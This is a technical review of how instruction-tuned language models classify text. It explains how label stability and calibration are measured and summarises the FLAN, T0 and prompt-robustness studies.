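# Stability and Calibration of Instruction-Tuned Language Models in Text Classification

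## How a language model classifies text, and how stability and calibration are measured

Text classification means sorting texts into a fixed set of categories, such as spam or not spam for emails, or complaint, question or praise for messages to a shop. The older method is to train a fairly small model on labelled examples of one task. A large language model can classify texts from a written instruction alone. People who use one this way usually pick an instruction-tuned model, which has gone through a stage of training on written instructions paired with answers.

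Accuracy, the share of labels that are right, does not measure a classifier's stability or calibration. A classifier is stable if it gives a message the same label when it is run again or when the instruction is reworded. It is calibrated if, for example, the labels it gives a probability of 90% are right 90% of the time. Researchers measure both properties in several ways that do not always agree, and these methods differ first in how they obtain a label from the model.

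### Pretraining and the two senses of "instruction tuning"

A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Developers produce a base model through pretraining, in which they adjust the model's weights, the numbers that govern this computation, until it predicts the next token well across a very large body of text. Given a customer's message, a base model may simply continue it, perhaps with another complaint, because it was trained to continue text.

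Instruction tuning is further training on many tasks at once. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, built the early model FLAN by rewriting 62 existing datasets as instructions with answers, and they tested it on kinds of task left out of the training. The data still aim to cover many tasks but now come from more varied sources. *StatLLaMA* (2026) lists reworked datasets, manual annotations, synthetic examples from stronger models and records of real use. Before releasing an instruct model, developers usually add preference training, which steers the model towards answers that people rate highly. Comparing a base model with its instruct version therefore measures the combined effect of both stages, unless the experiment separates them.

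The term "instruction tuning" also has a much narrower meaning. In *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification*, Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2025) use it for training a model only on labelled patent texts, each turned into a prompt with the label as its answer. *Integrating Text and Time-Series into (Large) Language Models to Predict Medical Outcomes* (2025) uses the term in the same way, and *Instruction Tuned Models are Quick Learners* (2023) explicitly states that instruction tuning can be single-task or multi-task. Calling the single-task form "instruction-format fine-tuning" avoids confusing the two.

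After broad instruction tuning, a model may see the categories complaint, question and praise for the first time in the user's prompt, and it is natural to compare it with the base model it came from. Instruction-format fine-tuning trains the model on many messages with exactly these labels in exactly this format, so the natural comparison is with another way of training on the same messages. Evidence that broad tuning makes a model overconfident is therefore of little use in judging a model fine-tuned on ten thousand customer messages. A model can also go through both kinds of tuning. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one of the models that Yousefiramandi and Cooney fine-tuned, had already been through broad instruction tuning.

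### Three ways to get a label

Take the message "My parcel came two weeks late and nobody answers my emails." The right label is complaint.

One method classifies a message by comparing the probabilities the model gives to each label, without generating any text. The prompt contains the message, asks for its category and ends with "Answer:". Suppose the model gives "complaint" a probability of 0.42 as the next token, "question" 0.06 and "praise" 0.02. The predicted label is "complaint" because it has the highest probability of the three. The remaining 0.50 is spread over tokens that are not labels, such as "The" or "This". An experimenter can therefore divide each label's probability by the sum of the three to get 0.84, 0.12 and 0.04, which makes the confidence in "complaint" 0.84.

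That figure depends on the choice of label words. As Wei and colleagues pointed out, a model may spread its probability over many ways of giving the same answer, so "complaint" loses probability to "grievance" and "criticism". Their remedy was to list the permitted answers in the prompt. When a label has several tokens, its probability is the product of theirs, so longer labels tend to get lower probabilities simply because of their length. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, computed the perplexity of each candidate answer, a measure that averages over its tokens, and normalised the results into a distribution. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared single letters, A to D. However, instruct models often open with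 "Sure" or "Certainly", which leaves less probability for the letters in the first position. A model can also favour one letter or word regardless of the message, which is called label bias.

Another method lets the model write its answer and has a program parse it. A verbalizer specifies the text that stands for each class, such as the word "complaint", the letter A, or an entry in a list written in JSON, a format that software can read. If the model writes "This customer is clearly unhappy", the parser finds no label, and the experimenter has to decide how to score the answer. Yousefiramandi and Cooney counted such answers as wrong. Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, put them in an extra class, N/A. Answers that don't follow the expected format can greatly lower measured accuracy. Tichý, Marklová and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models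 for Linguistic Annotation*, had models modernise old English spellings. This is not strictly classification, but it needs the same parsing. Accuracy was generally above 97%, but gpt-oss-120b scored 32.35%. It filled the answer field with words such as "normalization" and put the modern spelling, if it gave one, in its explanation.

When a model writes its answer, its confidence can also be measured in several ways. An experimenter can read the probabilities of the tokens that make up the label, or ask the model for a percentage. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked the model for one of seven expressions from "very low" to "very high", which they mapped to evenly spaced values between 0 and 1. In another method, called P(True), they showed the model an answer, asked whether it was correct and read the probability of the token "true". These methods may give different numbers for the same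 label, so a report that a model is overconfident should include how confidence was measured. Huang and colleagues consider it poorly understood whether the confidence a model states reflects its actual confidence.

Finally, one can dispense with words and add a classification head. As the model processes the message it computes, at the last token, a long list of numbers called a hidden state. The head is a small layer, often a single one, that turns this list into one score per class. A function called the softmax turns the scores *z* into probabilities:

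pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Scores of 2.0 for complaint, 0.1 for question and −1.0 for praise become probabilities of about 0.83, 0.12 and 0.04, and the confidence is 0.83. Such a head can return only one of the three classes. If a message may be both a complaint and a question, the head computes a separate yes-or-no probability for each class. It needs labelled examples to train on and access to the model's hidden states, so *Speech-Based Cognitive Screening* (2025) could use one only on models with openly available weights.

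Softmax outputs add up to one, but that does not make them match the model's accuracy. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) cites a result that logistic regression is inherently overconfident, even with plenty of data and few parameters. A single-layer head on a frozen model is a form of logistic regression.

### Stability depends on what changes

Instruction wording is the change that most users will make without noticing. Errica and colleagues measured its effect with 30 versions of each task description, all with the same meaning. For each text they averaged the predictions over the versions and computed the normalised entropy of the result, which they call sensitivity:

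S = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ / ln C

Here pₖ is the average probability of class k over the wordings and C is the number of classes. If the model labels the parcel message a complaint under all 30 wordings, S is 0. If it labels the message a complaint under 20 and a question under 10, S is 0.58, and an even three-way split gives 1. Computing S requires no true labels, so a shop could use it on messages that nobody has read. Without true labels, however, S can't measure accuracy, and a model that gives the same wrong label under every wording also scores 0.

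Changing the verbalizer renames the answers without changing the question. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026) compared this with other changes on a single model, GPT-4.1, which judged whether later astronomy papers had answered each of 90 research questions. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, so 1 is complete agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Two repeats of the identical set-up agreed at 0.95 and 0.91. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning lowered kappa to 0.68. Replacing the label names with neutral codes such as L1 and L2, while keeping every definition, lowered it to 0.57, and the model never used the code for one of the four labels. The model had evidently relied partly on the connotations of the names. The sample was small and the categories were hard (two human annotators agreed at only 0.17),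 so the drops might well be smaller for clear-cut customer messages.

Example order matters only for in-context learning, where the prompt contains a few labelled messages before the new one. Reordering the same examples can change the label the model gives. Errica and colleagues cite a 2021 finding by Zhao and colleagues that reordering could reduce accuracy on sentiment analysis almost to chance.

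The random seed determines the random choices made during training, such as the starting values of a new classification head. Fine-tuning the same model on the same data with different seeds therefore produces different classifiers. This variation does not affect users who only write prompts for a finished model.

A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each token. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most likely token, so repeated runs should in theory give the same answer, but in practice the answers can still vary. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five models ten times on eight tasks under supposedly deterministic settings, and none had repeatable accuracy on all eight. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) attributes this variation to tiny hardware differences in floating-point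 arithmetic, which grow until a different token becomes the most likely. Outputs such as "Complaint" and "It is a complaint" differ as text but give the same label, so Atil and colleagues counted agreement separately for the raw output and for the parsed answer, which is all that matters for classification.

The noise affects some messages more than others. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that it is negligible for token probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8, which suggests that borderline messages are the most likely to change labels. Higher temperatures add deliberate randomness. In a test by Tichý and colleagues on the uses of the word "like", repeated runs of GLM-5.1 agreed at a kappa of 0.89 to 0.92 up to temperature 1, and at 0.74 at temperature 1.5. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was perfectly repeatable at temperatures 0 and 0.5 but had lower prediction quality,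 so repeatability does not guarantee correct labels.

### The same accuracy, different labels

Most papers report stability as a spread in accuracy, such as 84% for the best prompt and 76% for the worst. This spread can miss many changes in individual labels. Suppose two versions of a classifier each label 80 of 100 messages correctly, so the spread is zero. If they give the same wrong labels to the same 20 messages, they agree on all 100, but if they fail on two separate sets of 20, they disagree on 40.

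Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, measured both things. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, an older and smaller language model, with five seeds on each of 13 standard tasks, and for every pair of seeds they computed consistency, the share of test items that received the same label:

consistency = (number of items with the same label from both models) / N

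On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, accuracy averaged 85.05% with a standard deviation of only 0.24 points. Anyone looking at that column would call the model stable. Yet consistency was 94.78%, so about one label in twenty depended on the seed. In an average pair, both models were right on 82% of the questions and both wrong on 12%, and on the remaining 5% one was right and the other wrong. That is far from the worst case that the accuracy would allow, and still some twenty times the spread in accuracy. ("Consistency" has a different meaning for Errica and colleagues, who use it for how similarly a model treats different texts of the same class.)

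A few swapped labels may cancel out in an estimate of the proportion of complaints in a year's mail, but they still matter when the labels are used to route each customer's complaint to the right desk.

### Confidence against accuracy

A model's confidence under one prompt doesn't show how stable its answer is across prompts. For the same message, it could give "complaint" a probability of 0.95 under one wording of the prompt and "question" 0.95 under another. Calibration is a separate test that compares the model's confidence with how often its labels are correct over many messages.

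The commonest measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). The experimenter sorts predictions into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps with weights for the number of predictions in each:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accₘ − confₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of predictions in bin m, N is the total number of predictions, and accₘ and confₘ are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. Suppose a model labels 100 customer messages, 80 with a confidence of 0.95 and 20 with a confidence of 0.60.

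| Confidence | Messages | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 80 | 68 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 0.60 | 20 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Accuracy is 80 out of 100, or 0.80, and ECE is 0.08. All of the calibration error comes from the confident group, whose confidence should have been 0.85. Correcting that confidence would not change any labels. Temperature scaling, which divides all of a model's scores by one fitted number, can therefore improve calibration without changing accuracy.

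A classifier can have a low ECE without being useful. Suppose 60 of the 100 messages are complaints, and a second classifier labels every message a complaint with a confidence of 0.60, regardless of its content. All its predictions fall in one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.60, so its ECE is 0. The model that classifies 80 messages correctly has a higher ECE of 0.08. Lane lists this first among seven disadvantages of ECE.

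The Brier score does not have this blind spot. In its simplest form it is the mean squared difference between the confidence cᵢ and the outcome oᵢ, which is 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong:

Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ (cᵢ − oᵢ)²

The model in the table scores 0.158, and the constant classifier, which ignores the text, scores 0.240; lower is better. The model's score starts from a base difficulty of 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.160. Miscalibration adds 0.008, and the score then falls by 0.010 because the model's confidence separates a group of predictions that is right more often from one that is right less often. Neither adjustment applies to the constant classifier, so its score equals its base difficulty, 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.240.

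Published Brier scores are on different scales. Many authors sum the squared errors over all the classes, and some then divide by the number of classes. If the model in the table splits its leftover probability evenly between the other two labels, the same 100 predictions score 0.158 by the simple formula, 0.337 when summed over the three classes, and 0.112 after dividing that sum by three.

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) looks only at the probability that the model gave to the true label:

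NLL = −(1/N) Σᵢ ln p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Here yᵢ is the true label of message xᵢ. Training a classification head normally minimises this same quantity. With the same even split, the model in the table has an NLL of 0.67, and two thirds of that comes from the 12 messages it labelled wrongly with 0.95 confidence. If the constant classifier assigns probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 to match the true shares, its NLL is 0.90. Confident mistakes increase NLL sharply, and a true label with probability zero makes it infinite. Lane warns that a few wrong labels in the test data can therefore distort it badly.

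### Which labels count, and how wide the bins are

With three classes, the model gives each message three probabilities, and the ECE of 0.08 used only the highest. This is top-label ECE, which *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) calls perhaps the most reported version for tasks with more than two classes. Many papers call it simply "ECE", and others call it "confidence ECE". *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) tries to sort out this confusion. The alternative is to test every probability, including the small ones for labels the model did not choose. The class-wise version in *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023) bins the predictions separately for each class and then averages across classes. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues include the confidence in all four answer options of each question.

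ECE depends on whether it is computed over all labels or only the top label. When all 300 probabilities from the 100 messages are pooled, 80 are the confident group's top-label probabilities, which have a gap of 0.10. Another 160 are the probabilities of 0.025 assigned to that group's other labels. Of these, 12 belong to the true label, a rate of 0.075, so the gap is 0.05. The remaining 60 have no gap. The pooled ECE is therefore 0.053 for the same predictions. It falls much further in tasks with dozens of classes, because most of the probabilities and their gaps are tiny. An ECE over all labels is not comparable to a top-label ECE.

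The choice of bins is also arbitrary. Ten, 15 and 20 bins of equal width are common, and wide bins can hide overconfidence and underconfidence that cancel out. If the model had labeled 18 of the 20 low-confidence messages in the example correctly, it would have been underconfident on those 20 and overconfident on the rest, with an ECE of 0.14. With a single bin, the average confidence would be 0.88 and the accuracy 0.86, for an ECE of 0.02. Bins that each hold the same number of predictions help when confidences cluster near 1, and they typically give a higher ECE than bins of equal width.

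Small samples, by contrast, inflate the measured ECE. If a model's true accuracy is 0.60, its observed accuracy on twenty messages typically differs from that by about 0.11, and ECE counts deviations in either direction as error. The same model's measured ECE therefore falls as the test set grows, and a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 between models on a few hundred texts may be only noise.

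## The first evidence that instruction tuning improves zero-shot classification

About a month after Wei and colleagues published their work on FLAN in the autumn of 2021, Webson, Raffel and colleagues (2021) reported a very similar experiment in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*. They used a different base model and called the result T0. Both teams found large gains in zero-shot accuracy on kinds of task left out of the training. Later findings about unstable labels or inflated confidence have to be weighed against those gains.

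### Training tasks and held-out tasks

It is hard to decide what counts as a new task in such an experiment. A model trained on film reviews from one website may do well on reviews from another because it has learned to judge film reviews, without having learned to follow instructions. Wei and colleagues therefore sorted their 62 datasets into twelve clusters by type of task and counted a dataset as unseen only if the training had included nothing from its cluster. To test sentiment analysis, they trained one model on the other clusters. To test natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), they trained a separate model and also removed the paraphrase data, because the two tasks are so similar. "FLAN" is therefore a set of models trained with different clusters held out. All of them started from LaMDA-PT, a Google base model with 137 billion parameters.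 The team wrote ten instruction templates for each dataset, up to three of which reversed the task, for example by asking the model to write a film review instead of classifying one.

Webson and colleagues trained one main model and held out four tasks at once: natural language inference, identifying what a pronoun refers to, choosing the right ending for a passage, and deciding whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. They started from a version of T5, a Google model with 11 billion parameters. They collected prompts from 36 contributors at 24 institutions and encouraged them to write in varied styles. One prompt for spotting duplicate questions is written from the viewpoint of a website administrator deciding whether to merge two posts.

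### Gains over GPT-3 and over the base model

Both teams compared their models with GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, which had no instruction tuning. FLAN had higher zero-shot accuracy on 20 of 25 datasets. T0 matched or exceeded GPT-3 on 9 of 11, at about a sixteenth of the size. However, the teams scored their models differently. For the 20 of 25, Wei and colleagues used the template that scored best on labelled development examples. Webson and colleagues reported the median over all their prompts and refused to select the best one, arguing that doing so leaks information from the evaluation data. Someone with no labelled examples can't identify the best prompt either, so the T0 method is closer to real zero-shot use.

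GPT-3 also differed from FLAN in its pretraining data, so comparing FLAN with its own base model better isolates the effect of instruction tuning. The table shows some of the classification results, in per cent. The FLAN column gives the mean and standard deviation across templates, and the last column gives the results of a model fine-tuned on the dataset itself.

| Dataset | Task | Chance | Base model | FLAN | Fine-tuned |
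|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Sentiment of short film comments | 50.0 | 51.0 | 92.6 ± 1.7 | 97.5 |
| IMDB | Sentiment of film reviews | 50.0 | 76.9 | 94.1 ± 0.4 | 95.5 |
| MRPC | Do two sentences mean the same? | 50.0 | 53.7 | 69.1 ± 1.3 | 90.4 |
| RTE | Inference, two labels | 50.0 | 73.3 | 78.3 ± 7.9 | 92.5 |
| CB | Inference, three labels | 33.3 | 42.9 | 64.1 ± 14.7 | 93.6 |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions on a passage | 50.0 | 81.0 | 80.2 ± 3.1 | 91.2 |

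The largest gain was on SST-2. Without examples, the base model scored close to chance there, but with five labelled examples in the prompt it reached 92.3%, almost the same as FLAN with none. So it could already recognise sentiment, and tuning mainly enabled it to do so from an instruction alone. This explanation is incomplete, because on IMDB the base model reached only 83.3% with one example. Tuning brought no gain on BoolQ, and the fine-tuned models outperformed FLAN on every dataset in the table, by 1.4 points on IMDB and almost 30 on CB.

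The base model and FLAN also received different prompts. The base model's prompts used a format that GPT-3's developers had worked out for GPT-3, because LaMDA-PT responded poorly to instructions. When Wei and colleagues asked it to translate "The dog runs" into French, for example, it added that the dog was running after the cat. Some of the measured gain may therefore come from the difference in prompts. Webson and colleagues used identical prompts for T0 and its base model and still found clear gains on all their held-out datasets, though this favors T0, which was trained on prompts of this kind.

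To test whether training on many tasks could have produced the gain without instructions, Wei and colleagues trained versions of FLAN on bare inputs and outputs, or with only the dataset's name before the input. Averaged over four held-out clusters, the version with instructions scored 55.2, the versions with dataset names about 47, and the version with bare inputs 37.3. The instructions evidently contributed a good deal to the gain.

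Instructions do not help on every task. On seven tests of commonsense and pronoun reference, most of which amount to finishing a sentence, FLAN outperformed its base model on only three. Pretraining already teaches a model to finish text, so an instruction adds little. Instructions hurt T0 on one such test, HellaSwag, where removing them raised median accuracy from 33.65% to 57.93%.

Some test texts may also have been in the pretraining data, which came largely from the web. Wei and colleagues checked for this by rescoring FLAN on only the test texts that did not overlap with that data. On RTE, this removed about a third of the texts, and accuracy changed from 84.1% to 84.2%. Across all the datasets, they found no sign that overlap had inflated the results much.

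### The disagreement about model size

Wei and colleagues repeated the experiment at five model sizes. Instruction tuning improved performance on held-out tasks at 68 and 137 billion parameters but lowered it at 8 billion and below. They suggested that learning about forty training tasks uses all of a small model's capacity, leaving none for new tasks.

T0's results are hard to reconcile with that explanation, because its 3-billion-parameter version improved as well as its 11-billion-parameter one. Webson and colleagues pointed to two differences from FLAN that might explain this. T5 had first learned to fill in missing stretches of text, which they considered a more effective form of pretraining, and their prompts were more varied. They did not test either explanation separately. FLAN's threshold is therefore best read as a result for one model family and one training mixture. Developers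 have since released instruct models far below that threshold, such as the one-billion-parameter Llama model that Yousefiramandi and Cooney fine-tuned on patents.

### Spread across prompts in 2021

Both teams were already measuring stability, at least as a spread in accuracy. For FLAN, the spread depended heavily on the task. The standard deviation across templates was at most 2.5 points on the four sentiment datasets, but 7.9 on RTE and 14.7 on CB. The CB test set has only 56 texts, so each text accounts for 1.8 points of accuracy, but that explains only part of the spread. The template that did best on the development data scored 83.9%, or eleven more correct texts than the average template. Depending on the wording, a user who wrote one reasonable instruction for CB could have concluded that FLAN was a good classifier or a poor one.

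Labelled examples in the prompt usually reduced the spread. On CB they cut the standard deviation from 14.7 to 4.4 points and raised mean accuracy to 82.6%. On RTE the standard deviation fell only from 7.9 to 6.9 points.

A natural remedy is to train on more wordings. Wei and colleagues wrote ten templates per dataset to keep the model from depending on any one of them, and were surprised to find that ten gave hardly better accuracy on new tasks than one. Webson and colleagues had more encouraging results when they measured both median accuracy and the interquartile range, the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of scores across prompts. Going from one training prompt per dataset to an average of 5.7 raised the median on 8 of 11 held-out datasets and narrowed the range on 7. Adding prompts that changed the task itself, such as writing a question to fit an answer, further improved results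 on most datasets. Adding more datasets did much less for stability than adding prompts. Going from 39 to 49 datasets raised the median on all five datasets they checked but narrowed the range on only one. In some cases a few prompts always did badly, so the range widened as the others improved.

Webson and colleagues also ran GPT-3 on RTE with the ten prompts they had used for T0. The prompt published by GPT-3's developers gave 58.8%, below the 63.5% reported in the developers' paper, and the other nine gave roughly chance accuracy, with a median of 52.96%. The interquartile range was only 1.28 points, but this is weak evidence of stability because nearly all the scores were close to chance. T0 stayed well above GPT-3 on this task across different prompts, which is better evidence of its robustness than a comparison of interquartile ranges.

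Neither team reported how many individual texts changed label from one wording to another, which is the kind of change Errica and colleagues later measured.

### Newer evidence of gains

FLAN, T0 and the GPT-3 they were compared with are now outdated, but a later study of 41 models also found that instruction tuning improved accuracy, in this case at classifying users' requests by intent. Many other recent studies compare a model that is already instruction-tuned with people or with trained classifiers. These comparisons are more useful to someone choosing a method, but they provide less evidence of what the tuning contributed.

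*Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers* (Törnberg, 2024) tested GPT-4 on identifying politicians' political affiliation from a single message on X. GPT-4 was more accurate than human coders and supervised models in all 11 countries, with an accuracy of 0.934 on the American messages. It did well on messages with implicit references, which the supervised models got wrong. GPT-4 is instruction-tuned, but it also had far more pretraining than the supervised models, so the result can't be attributed to instruction tuning alone.

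Chae and Davidson (2025), in *Large Language Models for Text Classification*, compared ten models, with tens of millions to hundreds of billions of parameters, on stance detection (deciding whether a text is for or against something). The largest models generally predicted best, even with few or no examples, but smaller fine-tuned models came close enough at low cost to be a sensible choice. On complex tasks, "instruction-tuned" models with openly available weights rivalled the best commercial ones. Chae and Davidson use that term for training that combines a prompt with labelled data for the task (instruction-format fine-tuning), so their result for open models supports this narrow practice but has little bearing on instruction tuning in the broader sense.

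*Advancing Single and Multi-Task Text Classification Through Large Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama3-70B, trained to write the label, was more accurate than a fine-tuned RoBERTa-large at classifying newsgroup posts into 20 categories and spoken requests into 60 intents. Llama3-70B is about two hundred times larger, though, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of size from that of the prompt-and-answer format.

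### How many labelled examples replace a general model

The value of a zero-shot classifier depends on how much labelling it saves. Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024), in *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification*, estimated this on eight datasets. They fine-tuned two small models, BERT and RoBERTa-base, on growing numbers of labelled texts to find how many the small models needed to overtake larger general models. The general models included GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3 8B, which received either an instruction alone or an instruction with examples. The score was macro F1, which combines missed texts and false alarms for each class and then averages over the classes.

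Pecher and colleagues found that a small model needs about 100 labelled texts, on average, before its mean score over many runs exceeds the general model's. They repeated fine-tuning 100 times and most other methods 20 times, with different data splits, training examples and starting weights. They also computed a stricter threshold, at which the small model's mean minus one standard deviation exceeds the general model's mean plus one standard deviation. Suppose the fine-tuned small model averages 0.85 with a standard deviation of 0.04, and the prompted general model averages 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.02. The small model has passed the first threshold but not the second, because 0.81 is below 0.82. On average, the stricter threshold required two to three times as many labels.

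The table gives both points for the best model of each kind, with the stricter point after the slash. "None" means even the full dataset was not enough.

| Dataset | Classes | Labels to overtake zero-shot prompting | Labels to overtake in-context learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 2 | 350 / 900 | 9,000 / 20,000 |
| MRPC (same meaning) | 2 | 350 / 500 | 375 / 700 |
| CoLA (grammaticality) | 2 | 350 / 700 | 500 / none |
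| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 2 | 4,250 / 6,000 | 5,000 / none |
| AG News (news topics) | 4 | 40 / 60 | 300 / 800 |
| TREC (question types) | 6 | 30 / 50 | 250 / 600 |
| SNIPS (intents) | 7 | 30 / 40 | 50 / none |
| DBPedia (topics) | 14 | 40 / 40 | 50 / 100 |

The number of labels needed to beat zero-shot prompting varied widely around the average of 100. For sorting texts by topic or intent, 30 or 40 were enough, and one person could produce them in an hour. The two-class tasks needed at least 350, and BoolQ needed thousands. The zero-shot column has a mean of 680 and a median of 195, both well above the average of 100, which pools weaker models with the best ones.

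Zero-shot prompting had the lowest variance, and the stricter criterion raised its break-even points by only about 60% on average. But Pecher and colleagues used a single prompt, developed on Mistral-7B, for all models, so their repeated runs don't measure the effect of wording, the main source of instability for someone who only writes prompts. Varying the wording would increase the variance of prompting and raise the stricter break-even points. Less carefully chosen prompts would also lower its average score, which would lower the break-even points under both criteria, so the net effect is hard to guess. The general models may also have seen some of these datasets in training, in which case the small models would need fewer labels on new data.

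Pecher and colleagues also fine-tuned Flan-T5, Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B in an instruction format. With only ten labelled texts, these models came close to their full-dataset scores. BERT and RoBERTa needed between 40 and 20,000 labels to overtake the best of them on average, and on four of the eight datasets they never passed the stricter threshold.

### Why higher accuracy leaves calibration open

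Webson and colleagues took the permitted answer with the highest likelihood as T0's label and reported only accuracy. With two options, accuracy is the same whether the chosen labels have probabilities of 0.51 or 0.99.

FLAN's mean result on CB shows how much this leaves undetermined. Tuning raised accuracy from 0.43 to 0.64. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the base model's average confidence was 0.50, which is 0.07 too high. If the tuned model's average confidence were 0.65, the excess would have shrunk to 0.01. If it were 0.90, the excess would have grown to 0.26, and ECE would be at least that large, because it can never be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy. Both cases have exactly the same gain in accuracy. In general,

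change in excess confidence = change in average confidence − change in accuracy

and an accuracy table supplies only the last term. If confidence stayed where it was, better accuracy would make an overconfident model *less* overconfident. Tuning makes the problem worse on average only if it raises confidence by more than it raises accuracy.

Very high accuracy limits how overconfident a model can be on average. Confidence cannot exceed 1, so on IMDB, where FLAN was right 94.1% of the time, its average confidence could be at most 0.06 too high. On CB, the limit was 0.36.

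## The same instruction in different words

The wordings in the FLAN and T0 experiments came from people preparing data for those models. Users, however, write instructions without knowing which wordings the models were trained on. Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023), in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, measured how much accuracy falls when an instruction's wording was not in the training data. Later researchers have disputed how much of such instability comes from the model and how much from vague prompts or faulty scoring.

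### 319 instructions from 36 students

Sun and colleagues recruited 36 graduate students who worked on language processing. For each task, twelve of them each wrote one instruction that they would use with an instruction-tuned model and no examples, which produced 319 instructions. The tasks came from MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, and a smaller version of BIG-bench, a varied collection of tasks that many researchers built together. The main test used 20 of the new instructions for MMLU, whose questions all have the same form, and ten for each of 14 BIG-bench tasks.

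For comparison, the team searched the models' published training data for instructions that suited each type of task, such as "Pick one category for the following text." They tested two sizes of Flan-T5 (T5 trained on an enlarged FLAN collection), two sizes of Alpaca (Meta's LLaMA trained on another instruction set) and T0++, a version of T0. They always took the permitted answer with the highest score as the predicted label.

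The table gives accuracy in per cent with seen instructions, then with unseen ones. The figure after ± is the standard deviation across instructions.

| Model | Binary classification | Multi-class classification | BIG-bench question answering | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-3B | 66.5 ± 3.8 → 61.1 ± 6.9 | 55.6 ± 0.7 → 52.1 ± 5.4 | 59.0 ± 2.1 → 56.0 ± 7.3 | 48.1 ± 0.3 → 47.5 ± 0.9 |
| Flan-T5-11B | 65.6 ± 6.0 → 63.6 ± 6.1 | 58.7 ± 0.5 → 55.9 ± 5.5 | 67.9 ± 1.8 → 64.6 ± 8.5 | 53.2 ± 0.2 → 52.7 ± 0.8 |
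| T0++ (11B) | 66.1 ± 2.1 → 54.7 ± 4.3 | 42.0 ± 2.1 → 41.4 ± 2.4 | 54.1 ± 4.1 → 54.7 ± 3.7 | 48.3 ± 0.9 → 48.5 ± 0.9 |
| Alpaca-7B | 53.8 ± 3.4 → 52.4 ± 6.5 | 32.1 ± 2.2 → 16.4 ± 3.5 | 48.6 ± 2.8 → 45.3 ± 6.5 | 41.9 ± 0.6 → 39.7 ± 2.2 |
| Alpaca-13B | 57.9 ± 4.8 → 54.1 ± 5.6 | 36.7 ± 1.8 → 22.7 ± 7.5 | 53.9 ± 2.2 → 51.7 ± 5.7 | 47.8 ± 0.5 → 47.0 ± 0.8 |

The accuracy loss depended on the combination of model and task. Alpaca-7B lost about half its accuracy on multi-class tasks but only 1.4 points on binary ones. T0++ showed the opposite pattern, falling from 66.1% to 54.7% on binary classification, not far above chance, and hardly changing on other tasks. Flan-T5-11B lost only two to three points on either kind of classification. Sun and colleagues write that the average loss was more than five points, but the overall losses in their results table range from 2.2 to 5.6 points per model and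 average 3.8.

For Flan-T5-11B, the increase in spread is more worrying than the drop in average accuracy. On question answering, its mean accuracy fell by 3.4 points with unseen instructions, while the standard deviation rose from 1.8 to 8.5 points. Unseen instructions within one standard deviation of the mean would give accuracies from about 56% to 73%.

The experiment's design limits its conclusions in two ways. The seen instructions were general enough to fit any task of a given type, while the students wrote theirs for MMLU or for one BIG-bench task, so the two groups differed in style as well as familiarity. The results also show that the models were sensitive to wording after instruction tuning, but without base models for comparison, they don't show whether the tuning caused that sensitivity.

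### A familiar wrong instruction beats an unfamiliar right one

Sun and colleagues also tested Flan-T5-11B with several kinds of instruction on seven BIG-bench datasets. Some instructions were correct but new to the model, written by the students or by the task's designer. Others came from the training data but belonged to an unrelated task with the same form of answer. On average, the model was more accurate with the wrong instructions from its training data than with the correct but unfamiliar ones.

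This is less surprising given that a prompt contains clues to the task besides the instruction. Suppose the instruction is to name the topic of a news article, but the text is a customer's message about a late parcel and the options are complaint, question and praise. The options make the real task fairly obvious, and only those three answers are scored. A familiar instruction may help mainly by making the model more likely to give a certain form of answer, even if the instruction describes the wrong task.

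Sun and colleagues repeated the comparison with Flan-T5 models from 80 million to 11 billion parameters, and the gap between seen and unseen instructions did not clearly shrink as the models got larger. They noted that models with 175 billion parameters or more might behave differently, but they did not test any.

They explained the losses in terms of the model's hidden states. For each prompt, they took the hidden state from the second-to-last layer when Flan-T5-11B produced its first answer token, then measured the straight-line distance from each unseen instruction to the nearest seen one.

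| Task group | Average distance to nearest seen instruction | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 19.8 | −0.5 |
| Binary classification | 25.3 | −2.0 |
| Multi-class classification | 26.1 | −2.8 |
| Question answering | 37.9 | −3.4 |

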